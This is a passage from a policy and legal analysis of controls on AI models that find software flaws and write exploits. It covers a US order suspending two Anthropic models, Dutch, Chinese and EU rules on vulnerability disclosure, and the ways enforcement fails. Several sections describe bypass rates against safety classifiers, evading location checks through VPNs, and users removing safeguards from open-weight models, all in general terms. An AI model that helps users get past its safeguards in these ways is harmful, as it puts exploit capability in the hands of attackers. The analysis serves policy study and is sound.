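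The 99% figure covers only one bypass technique, so it doesn't measure how often Fable 5 refuses dangerous requests or resists bypasses in general. Even with this technique, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors use of the model so that it can stop attacks in progress. Still, the figure would be more reassuring with a limit on retries.

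Suppose the engineer with the compression library asks Fable 5 for a security review. The classifier may well treat her request as ambiguous and send it to Opus 4.8, which is less capable but might still find the flaw and write a patch. American export law would allow her all four outputs, so Anthropic's filter restricts her more than the law does. The filter checks content and not nationality, so it is equally strict with a user in Russia and can decide in seconds, which no licensing officer could do.

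Anthropic, a private company, carried out the output control here, and the government never published a rule about what Fable 5 may say. Officials demanded a fix, took the product off the market when they didn't get one, helped with the new classifier, had CAISI test it and then lifted the order. According to press accounts, they had at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible. They instead accepted a fix for one weakness in the safeguards, along with Anthropic's promises to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly and provide computing power for official tests.

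An arrangement like this is hard to challenge in court. Anthropic may refuse any request. Officials may not evade the First Amendment by coercing a private company, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that they can't use such pressure to punish or suppress views they dislike. But a user who wanted a blocked answer would have to persuade a judge that this principle extends to technical facts. She would also have to show that the government had made the decision to block it, which would be harder because Anthropic was already blocking many such requests before Lutnick wrote to it.

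Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models gave the same answers. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they would at least have been judging the bypass by the same criteria on 12 June.

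### Defenders and critics

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the order. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later, because Anthropic could switch its models back on but nobody can recall an exploit once it has spread.

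This is a reasonable way to treat an emergency if the shutdown does little harm. But defenders were using these models too, and Glasswing's partners lost two weeks of their short lead over attackers because of the order. Some of them waited longer, since the approval of 26 June covered only a set of American organisations. Loveless also assumes that using the model is a deemed export, which is the point most in doubt.

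Other critics saw political motives in the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called it "baffling" because the government had loosened controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off its own allies, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The R Street Institute asked why GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls if it could produce the same results. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. That makes the suspicion of retaliation understandable but doesn't prove retaliation. Jassy had told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about every leading developer's models, and the government relented quickly once Anthropic had a fix.

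Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order was badly made even if the government was right about the danger. He wants Congress to create a review agency with a range of remedies. A narrow bypass might call for a patch and monitoring, and an acute threat for an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours for its first review and 30 days to give written reasons, and a court could review the result. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon bypass would have called for a patch and monitoring. Anthropic provided both, but only after the models had become unavailable worldwide.

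Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the President expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In July, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now understood that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the scheme. One developer had already cooperated without receiving a letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

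### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. Anthropic did not join the case.

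Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint covered both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American sanctions. Lutnick had not relied on the sanctions law, but Legion wanted to prevent the government from using it as a fallback. That law reaches further than export control in some ways, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. It also contains the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials". If a model's answers count as such materials, the sanctions law is poorly suited to controlling them.

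The company also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. Legion's argument had some force, since Congress passed the export statute in 2018 without mentioning chatbots. A judge might still have deferred to the government on national security, as the judge in Karn's case did. Legion could also have lost before a court considered the argument, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review. The states lost their 2021 challenge over gun files for that reason. Courts can sometimes still hear claims that an agency exceeded its powers altogether.

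No judge ruled on these questions, because Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that the issue had been whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Most of the encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final answer. Commerce can therefore send the same letter to another company, which will know no more than Anthropic did about whether the letter is legal.

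### Remote access after June

Congress may settle whether remote use counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a foreign person's access to an item under American jurisdiction over a network such as the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, says the 2018 statute "does not explicitly address" remote access.

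The House bill was still pending in the Senate in June, and there is no sign of a vote since. In early December, Senator Jim Banks said that export control legislation from McCormick and others was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). His published remarks were about chip sales to China and did not name the Remote Access Security Act.

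Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is weak evidence of this, because legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that an agency may already have. If the Act became law, Commerce would have a far better answer to the objection that using Fable 5 isn't an export, but it would still have to show that the model is a controllable item and decide which foreigners need a licence. The Act would strengthen control over access to the model without defining which answers are dangerous.

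The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile restricted some remote use without waiting for Congress. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to certain customers. The customers covered are firms with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. A data centre that takes on such a customer after it has the chips also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and described the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls".

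The legal basis is much firmer than in June. Chips are physical goods that have long been on the control list, and BIS can attach conditions to their use, so it doesn't have to claim that renting out a computer is an export. The practical change is still large, because BIS now expects data centres abroad to investigate who owns their customers. In 2009 it did not even require cloud providers to ask their customers' nationality.

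The November rule is aimed at companies that want enough computing power to train or run advanced models of their own. It doesn't affect the answers a person in China gets from an American chatbot, because he isn't renting a data centre. BIS appears to have published no guidance on when such an answer counts as controlled technology. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

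## Rules on research findings and vulnerabilities in Europe and China

The American order of June 2026 cut off access to two models because of what they might find or write. Some rules elsewhere apply to the finding itself, largely regardless of whether a person or a model made it. The Dutch government once required a virologist to get an export licence before he published a paper. China requires software makers to report flaws to the state and limits whom researchers may tell about them abroad. The EU requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using. In October 2026 China also proposed controls on AI tools that find flaws or write malicious code.

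### A licence for a bird-flu paper

Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, led a group that altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have respiratory systems similar to ours, so the altered virus might have spread easily between people too. The group wanted to publish its method for making the virus.

EU export rules covered H5N1 and technical information about it. In March 2012 the Dutch government said in a letter that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required a permit. The government had already issued one for a small group of health experts to discuss the work in Geneva, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. The responsible minister would weigh health, science and safety when deciding on publication.

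Fouchier relied on the exemptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013) quotes the EU rules, which describe such research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". He argued that his methods were well known and that he wanted to understand how H5N1 spreads among mammals. But he had also said that the study would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which made it sound less basic. A Dutch official replied that the exemption did not apply. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reports that he vowed to "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript".

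He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without a permit. He applied under protest and received the permit on 27 April 2012, and the paper came out that June.

Erasmus then sued to establish that he had never needed permission. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the judges held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. They read the exemptions strictly and did not let scientists decide which research is basic.

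The judges had a point that researchers should not decide for themselves whether they are exempt, since such an exemption would not restrain anyone. Their test of purpose is less convincing, because almost every experiment tries to make something happen. Fouchier's group made the virus airborne partly to learn which changes allow it to spread, and the word "primarily" in the EU definition seems to require weighing the practical aim against the aim of learning. The test is also a poor way to deal with the government's real worry, which was that someone could misuse the recipe, because that danger is the same whatever the researcher's purpose.

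The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling against Fouchier on 15 July 2015, less than two years after it was made, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* recounts. The court acted on procedural grounds and did not decide whether his work was basic research. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, concludes that the scope of the exemption for basic research is contentious in both Europe and the United States.

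The public-domain exemption is circular when publication itself requires a government licence. Anyone may send a published paper anywhere, but on the Dutch view the author needs a licence to publish it. The EAR avoid this problem by excluding most research intended for publication. American courts would also be suspicious of a licence requirement for publication, as a prior restraint.

### What China's 2021 rules say

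Three Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products on 12 July 2021. The rules took effect on 1 September that year, as the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) noted at the time, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list them among China's current rules. "Network products" include software as well as hardware. Four articles matter most here:

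- Article 4 forbids anyone to illegally collect, sell or publish information about vulnerabilities.
- Article 6 encourages people who find a flaw in someone else's product to report it to the provider, the company or organisation that supplies the product.
- Article 7 requires the provider to check the flaw and get it fixed. It must report the flaw to MIIT within two days, and if the flaw is in a component from another supplier, it must tell that supplier immediately.
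- Article 9 restricts people who look for flaws and publish them. They must normally wait until the provider has a fix, and anyone who wants to publish sooner must go through an official assessment. They may not supply programs made specifically for harmful attacks, and may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the provider.

English-language accounts have overstated the scope of China's rules. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* reported that nobody may collect, sell or publish vulnerability information, omitting the word "illegally" from the ban. It also reported that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. But the two-day deadline in Article 7 applies to providers, and Article 6, as worded in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only encourages outsiders to report.

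In practice, outsiders may have less choice. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that many programs use to record what they do. Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains it. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported the flaw to them, according to a ZDNet report cited by the Atlantic Council. Alibaba hadn't written Log4j, although its own products may have contained it. The Atlantic Council concludes that researchers also seem to have to share flaws they find in other companies' code.

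Alibaba reported the vulnerability straight to the maintainer, as a defender would want, and Article 9 allowed this even though the maintainer was abroad. Alibaba got into trouble for not telling the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies would presumably learn to tell both, and might tell the ministry first.

### Whether the rules changed anything

The rules do some good for defenders. Among other duties, providers must get flaws patched promptly and help users protect themselves (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). This obliges companies to deal with embarrassing flaws they would rather ignore.

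The main objection is that the ministry may learn of a flaw long before a patch exists, and a state that runs hacking operations could obviously use that information. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* points out that the same flaw would probably affect users outside China, who have to wait. In 2022 Microsoft said that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought this probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but one year's increase could have other causes, and it doesn't show that any particular flaw went from the ministry to an attacker. *China* (2024), a study by the security firm Intrinsec, has one chapter on the measured impact of the rules and another that puts that impact in perspective.

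There is therefore better evidence that Chinese companies are under pressure to report to the state than that the state uses their reports to attack people. Foreign defenders have reason to worry either way, because they can't see what the ministry does with the reports.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU also requires companies to report flaws to the authorities, but only once attackers have started using them. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, treats a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The online platform for reports opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).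 Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

A manufacturer has three deadlines, which itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days:

- within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, an early warning
- within 72 hours, a fuller notification
- within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, a final report

The last deadline runs from when a fix is available, so the authorities may know about a flaw for much longer than two weeks before anyone can repair it. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. Each report goes at the same time to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the compliance site Sorena. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that the duty extends to open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, as far as they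 are involved in developing a product. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone isn't a steward.

Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability under this duty only if at least one attacker already knows about it. An early report therefore sacrifices less secrecy than a report to MIIT about a flaw that nobody has yet attacked, and it lets response teams warn other targets. But a central record of unpatched flaws is worth stealing, and a flaw known to one criminal gang can cause far more damage once many others learn of it.

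In October 2026 a leak showed how quickly that damage can become a threat. An AI team had helped find and verify two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and an attacker could use them to take over a server without a password. Details were due out on 22 October, but two days earlier someone posted on Hacker News, a discussion site, that the flaws existed. The post soon disappeared, but screenshots spread. PHP's developers released emergency updates on 21 October, while the Dutch government took its digital identity system offline and Finland's transport and communications agency shut some of its services, according to APPSO's *PHP爆雷引发全球紧急“拔网线”，别指望AI 拯救互联网* (2026).

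No one has shown that the leak came from the new reporting platform, and the Act requires a report only once there is evidence of exploitation. But the leak illustrates the risk of any system that tells more people about a flaw before the patch is ready. The European duty is less than three months old, so there has been little time to see whether the benefits of its warnings outweigh the harm from leaks.

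### China's draft list of AI technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. China would ban exports of some of these technologies and require permission for others.

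For cybersecurity, the draft distinguishes between finding flaws and writing attacks. In published answers to questions, the commerce ministry (2026) put technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code in the banned group, and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery in the restricted group. The ministry said that the banned technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that it did not want non-state groups to obtain it. The distinction is sensible because defenders need to find flaws more often than they need to produce new malware, but it is difficult to maintain when one general model does both.

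The restricted group also includes models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or with certain world-leading abilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Chan names Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max as Chinese models above that size, but the draft includes no model names.

Unlike the American order, the draft would not restrict most foreign users of hosted models. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts, but foreigners can use one through a website, an app or an API (the interface that lets other software call a model) without falling under the controls. The ministry also excluded lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter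 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the API exclusion without a further limit, but the ministry's answer referred only to "restricted" models, so it does not clearly cover a service built on a banned technology, such as one that sells foreigners new malware on request.

A model's answer about a software flaw seems even more clearly outside the draft than the model itself. The ministry said the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies, and a vulnerability report is a product of a discovery tool. The answer might still count as technology if it explained how to build such a tool.

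The Chinese security company 360, for example, has an AI system called 图龙锋 (Tulongfeng) that searches for flaws at scale in basic software, AI products and open-source projects around the world, according to 环球网's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026), which relies on the company's account. If the system meets the draft's technical criteria, 360 would need a licence to supply it to a foreign customer. The export list would not cover the flaws the system finds, but the 2021 rules would still restrict whom 360 could tell about them.

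The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It should therefore not cover GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in August. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Future open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry described as close to immediate approval. China would thus restrict a private transfer to one foreign customer more tightly than a release to everyone.

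The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and EconoTimes reported on 22 October that they had not issued a final catalogue. Companies must already register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so officials can learn who is buying these technologies before banning or restricting any of them.

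### Who acts, and what the state learns

The rules place the burden on different people and give governments different information:

| Rule | Who must act | What the state learns | What happens to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch export licence | The researcher, before publishing or sending the finding abroad | The whole finding, in advance | They wait for a decision |
| China's duty to report | The product's provider, within two days | Flaws that may have no patch | The provider must fix the flaw and help users |
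| China's limit on disclosure abroad | People who look for flaws and publish them | Nothing by itself | A foreign provider can hear at once, but other foreigners must wait |
| EU duty to report | The manufacturer, within 24 hours | Flaws that attackers already use | Response teams can warn other targets |
| China's draft list | The company exporting the AI technology | The buyer and the purpose | Foreigners may lose the tool but keep online access to a restricted model |

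Of these rules, only a licence requirement lets officials stop a finding from reaching anyone abroad. Unless disclosure is exempt, that includes the person who could fix the flaw. Officials must also judge each finding before it goes out, which was possible for one paper about a virus but would be much harder for the thousands of flaws that models now find.

A reporting duty still lets researchers share a finding, so it does much less harm if officials are slow. The risk is in how they use the information. A ban on disclosure abroad doesn't require officials to read anything, but it withholds the finding from foreign hospitals that use the software as well as from foreign spies.

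### The library's flaw in Rotterdam and Shenzhen

Suppose the engineer with the compression library works in Rotterdam. EU export law contains the same Wassenaar entries on intrusion software as American law, including the disclosure exemption. She can therefore send the maintainer everything the model produced. The short description and the patch are not on the control list, so she can also publish them.

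The longer, step-by-step description is the closest equivalent to Fouchier's paper. If Dutch officials took the same view as in 2012, they could ask her to get a licence before posting it publicly. She reviewed the library because her employer uses it, which is a practical aim on almost any reading, so the basic-research exemption would probably help her even less than it helped Fouchier.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not require her to report the flaw yet, because running the model's exploit on her own test machine is not an attack by a malicious actor. If her employer sells a product that contains the library and learns that criminals have used the flaw against it, the company must report this within 24 hours. From December 2027, the company will also have to tell the library's maintainer about a flaw it finds, even if nobody has exploited it. The AI company whose model found the flaw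 has no duty to report it under the Act, because it didn't make the library or the product.

If the engineer were in Shenzhen, the duty to report would start sooner. If her employer supplies a product containing the library, the employer must report the flaw to MIIT within two days and tell the maintainer immediately, even if the maintainer is in Canada. She may not disclose the unpublished flaw to a German company that uses the same library. She also may not publish the compiled exploit if it counts as a program made specifically for harmful attacks. It is less clear whether the proof of concept counts as one, because it only crashes the library and is meant to get the flaw repaired.

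AI makes the Chinese reporting duty more valuable to the state. A model that reviews a thousand libraries may find hundreds of flaws in a day. A provider has two days to report each one in its product to the ministry, but the maintainers still have to write, test and distribute the patches. Unless patching speeds up as much as discovery, the ministry's stock of unpatched flaws will grow.

Now suppose the German company asks a model run by a Chinese firm, over the internet, to review the library. The October draft would not affect this service if the model is merely restricted. But an answer describing an undisclosed flaw would reveal it to a foreigner other than the library's provider, which Article 9 prohibits for anyone it covers. The AI firm could argue that Article 9 covers only people who look for flaws and announce them to the public, and that a private answer to a customer isn't an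 announcement. The article's wording gives that argument some support, but its ban on telling foreigners also uses "provide", which fits a private answer well.

The engineer in Shenzhen could have the opposite problem if she used an American model. She would not disclose anything by receiving the first answer, because it would come from abroad. But if she then pasted the flaw into a new chat and asked for a patch, she would be giving an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign company that doesn't supply the library. The drafters of the 2021 rules were presumably thinking of researchers who sell flaws to foreign buyers, but the wording could also cover her request for a patch.

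## Where enforcement fails once an output exists

If the engineer in Shenzhen asked an American chatbot for a patch, China's ministry would probably never find out, because only she and the AI company would have a record of the conversation. American export officials have a similar problem. They can track a controlled machine by its serial number and send an inspector to check where it is, but the R Street Institute points out that a hosted model has no inventory to count and no site to visit. The model's answers are even harder to trace, since anyone who receives one can copy it for free.

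The AI company can at least try to stop a dangerous answer before sending it.

### What a filter gets wrong

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests in a day, and 1,000 of them seek an exploit. A filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other requests. (These figures are invented.) The filter stops 990 requests for exploits and misses 10. It also blocks 19,980 legitimate requests, so under 5% of its blocks are correct.

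The 99% describes how the filter treats people who want exploits. How often a block is correct also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that seek an exploit. The same filter gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Requests for exploits, per million | Stopped | Missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
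| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 19,800 | 33% |

The filter blocks about the same number of legitimate requests in every row, because nearly all requests are legitimate in each one. For half of its blocks to be correct at the original base rate, the filter would have to flag about 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 2%.

An AI company could also raise the base rate by using the filter only on accounts that already look suspicious. If one request in ten from those accounts sought an exploit, about 85% of blocks would be correct, but attackers with ordinary-looking accounts would get through. Staff couldn't realistically check every block by hand, because at five minutes each, the 20,970 blocks in the original example would take about 1,750 hours a day. The company can also reduce the harm from mistaken blocks, as Anthropic does when its classifier passes a blocked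 request to an older model.

The example makes the filter look better than it is by treating every request for an exploit as harmful, when some would come from people testing their own systems. The ten misses can also help more than ten attackers, because an attacker can share one answer with any number of others.

### A false location

A user in Russia can look like a customer in Canada by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server elsewhere. The AI company is the only party likely to notice. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the company can see, long before a regulator could, how people create accounts, how they pay, whether they use proxies and what patterns their questions follow.

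Anthropic has caught some users this way. Stout cites its disclosure that three Chinese AI companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, enough to leave a pattern. Someone who asks about one compression library leaves almost no pattern, and these figures exclude accounts that Anthropic never caught.

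If BIS investigated later, the AI company might have the question, the answer, a payment record and the address of the VPN server. Investigators would find little elsewhere. Just Security contrasts this with shipments, emails and meetings, which leave traces that investigators can find independently. The company would therefore hold the best evidence. Because it might itself be liable for the export, it would have a reason to keep fewer records unless the law requires them.

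Identity checks would narrow the gap. Banks must verify their customers' identities, but R Street notes that this duty comes from banking law and doesn't apply to AI companies, so Congress would probably have to create a similar one. The new duty could apply only to people who want exploit code. But a verified customer could still rent out her account, and independent researchers might find it hard to prove what they do for a living.

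### A forwarded answer

An American customer can pass every identity check and then email the model's answer abroad. She may need a licence to send a long explanation of how to exploit a software library, but often doesn't need one to send the compiled exploit.

The AI company's log ends when the user receives the answer. Later evidence is on the user's and recipient's devices, perhaps in an encrypted chat, or in a payment record. Investigators usually need a suspect before they can search any of these. A chatbot user has no employer guarding the file, and even a guarded file can be sold without the employer noticing right away. Peter Williams sold exploit code from a guarded offline network, and his employer didn't learn until 2024 that a foreign broker had some of it.

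After an attack, AI companies could search their logs for code that investigators recovered from the victim's machines. A match would identify the account that requested the code. This would catch careless attackers, but others could avoid a match by having another model rewrite the code before using it. The companies would also have to keep every customer's conversations for months, though many customers never ask about security.

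### Publication

If she posts the answer on a public website instead, anyone can detect it, the page is evidence, and the site's operator may know who posted it. The difficulty is legal, because publishing the answer generally takes it outside the EAR.

This gap is of limited use to a spy. A buyer who wants secret access to foreign computers has no reason to publish the exploit, since the library's maintainer would see it and start work on a patch. Publication is a bigger risk when the person posting wants attention or to embarrass a slow software company, and doesn't mind who else reads it.

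Congress or BIS could make an exception for exploits, as the EAR already do for files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun. A rule limited to working exploits for unpatched flaws would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that covered descriptions. Websites can also take exploit code down voluntarily. Removing it for even a few days might be useful while owners install a patch, although the spread of DeCSS suggests that a removal won't hold for long once people start making copies.

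### A patch that reveals the flaw

An attacker gets the library's patch along with everyone else and can compare it with the old code. Suppose the new version rejects any file whose header gives the wrong length. The attacker can infer that the old version accepted such files, make one and open it in the old version to see what happens. A model can help with each step.

Nobody could detect a user comparing an update with the version it replaces, because every responsible user downloads updates and a comparison made on one's own computer leaves no evidence for anyone else. Requiring a licence for the patch would be useless as well as harmful, because a patch that the maintainer can't distribute doesn't protect anyone.

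Owners need to install a patch before attackers can build an exploit from it. If most owners take ten days, an attacker who needs two weeks will be too late for most machines, but one whose model builds the exploit in an afternoon can reach nearly all of them. Automatic updates are therefore the most useful remedy, followed by warning hospitals and other large operators when to expect an urgent release.

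A maintainer can also release many repairs at once. A single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian. An attacker would have to work out which of those changes mattered. That used to be a serious obstacle, but tedium doesn't stop a model from examining all 271, so the protection is probably weakening.

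### A downloaded model

When someone runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no AI company handles her prompts or the model's answers. The website she downloaded the weights from may have a record of the download, but it has no access to what she asks the model. The only log of her prompts is on her machine, and she can delete it.

She can usually get past the safeguards too. Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that users can often remove them easily. The Decoder reported that in some tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting, so testers didn't have to remove any safeguards.

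The best evidence on how capable these models are comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June by Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

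AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But nobody was defending the simulated network, which may have made attacks easier, and AISI had only a few such networks to test on. It also warned that GLM-5.2's results didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

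Later results suggest that open-weight models can at least come close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out four months after Mythos Preview, nearly matched it on the ExploitBench benchmark. But closed models have kept improving. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models, and it could not complete the hardest stages of exploitation.

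Cost is not much of a barrier. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so the enforcement gap has to be narrowed beforehand. AISI suggests combining changes to training, better safeguards, audits and limits on access, but says no current method guarantees safety. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, yet argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That seems right in principle, since a law can be worth having even if some people escape it. But an acceptable level of risk is hard to define for exploits, because the same skill finds and repairs flaws.

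### A model in another country

An American requirement to test models before release wouldn't bind most of the relevant developers. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models. If an attacker uses a Chinese company's hosted service instead of downloading the weights, the company may have a log of the conversation, but American investigators would need Chinese help to get it.

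The United States can punish a foreign developer more easily than it can stop people from using the developer's model. In July the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what others may export to it. As Stout explains, this doesn't stop an American from downloading a model the company has published. A ban on the model file under the emergency powers law would run into that law's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

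China could do more, but it has conflicting aims. President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both more open-source AI and "security and controllability", according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Uren (2026) reported that month, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on such models. The draft that followed in October exempted technology already public through open-source releases, so for now China seems to have put openness first.

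Developers abroad advertised their independence as soon as Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted one as free from export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to the order, but the order could have influenced only the timing and marketing of the models, because training a leading model takes far longer than a day or two.

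They also argue that years of chip restrictions pushed China to build cheap open models. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, the Chinese open-weight share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before the June order, and low prices may explain much of it. Still, the growth shows that many customers already know how to switch.

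R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. For exploits, the answer depends on the task. An attacker who only needs the small flaw in the compression library can probably use GLM-5.3. One who needs to chain several new flaws through a well-defended network would lose more without access to the best American model, at least for a few months.

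### An agent that does the work itself

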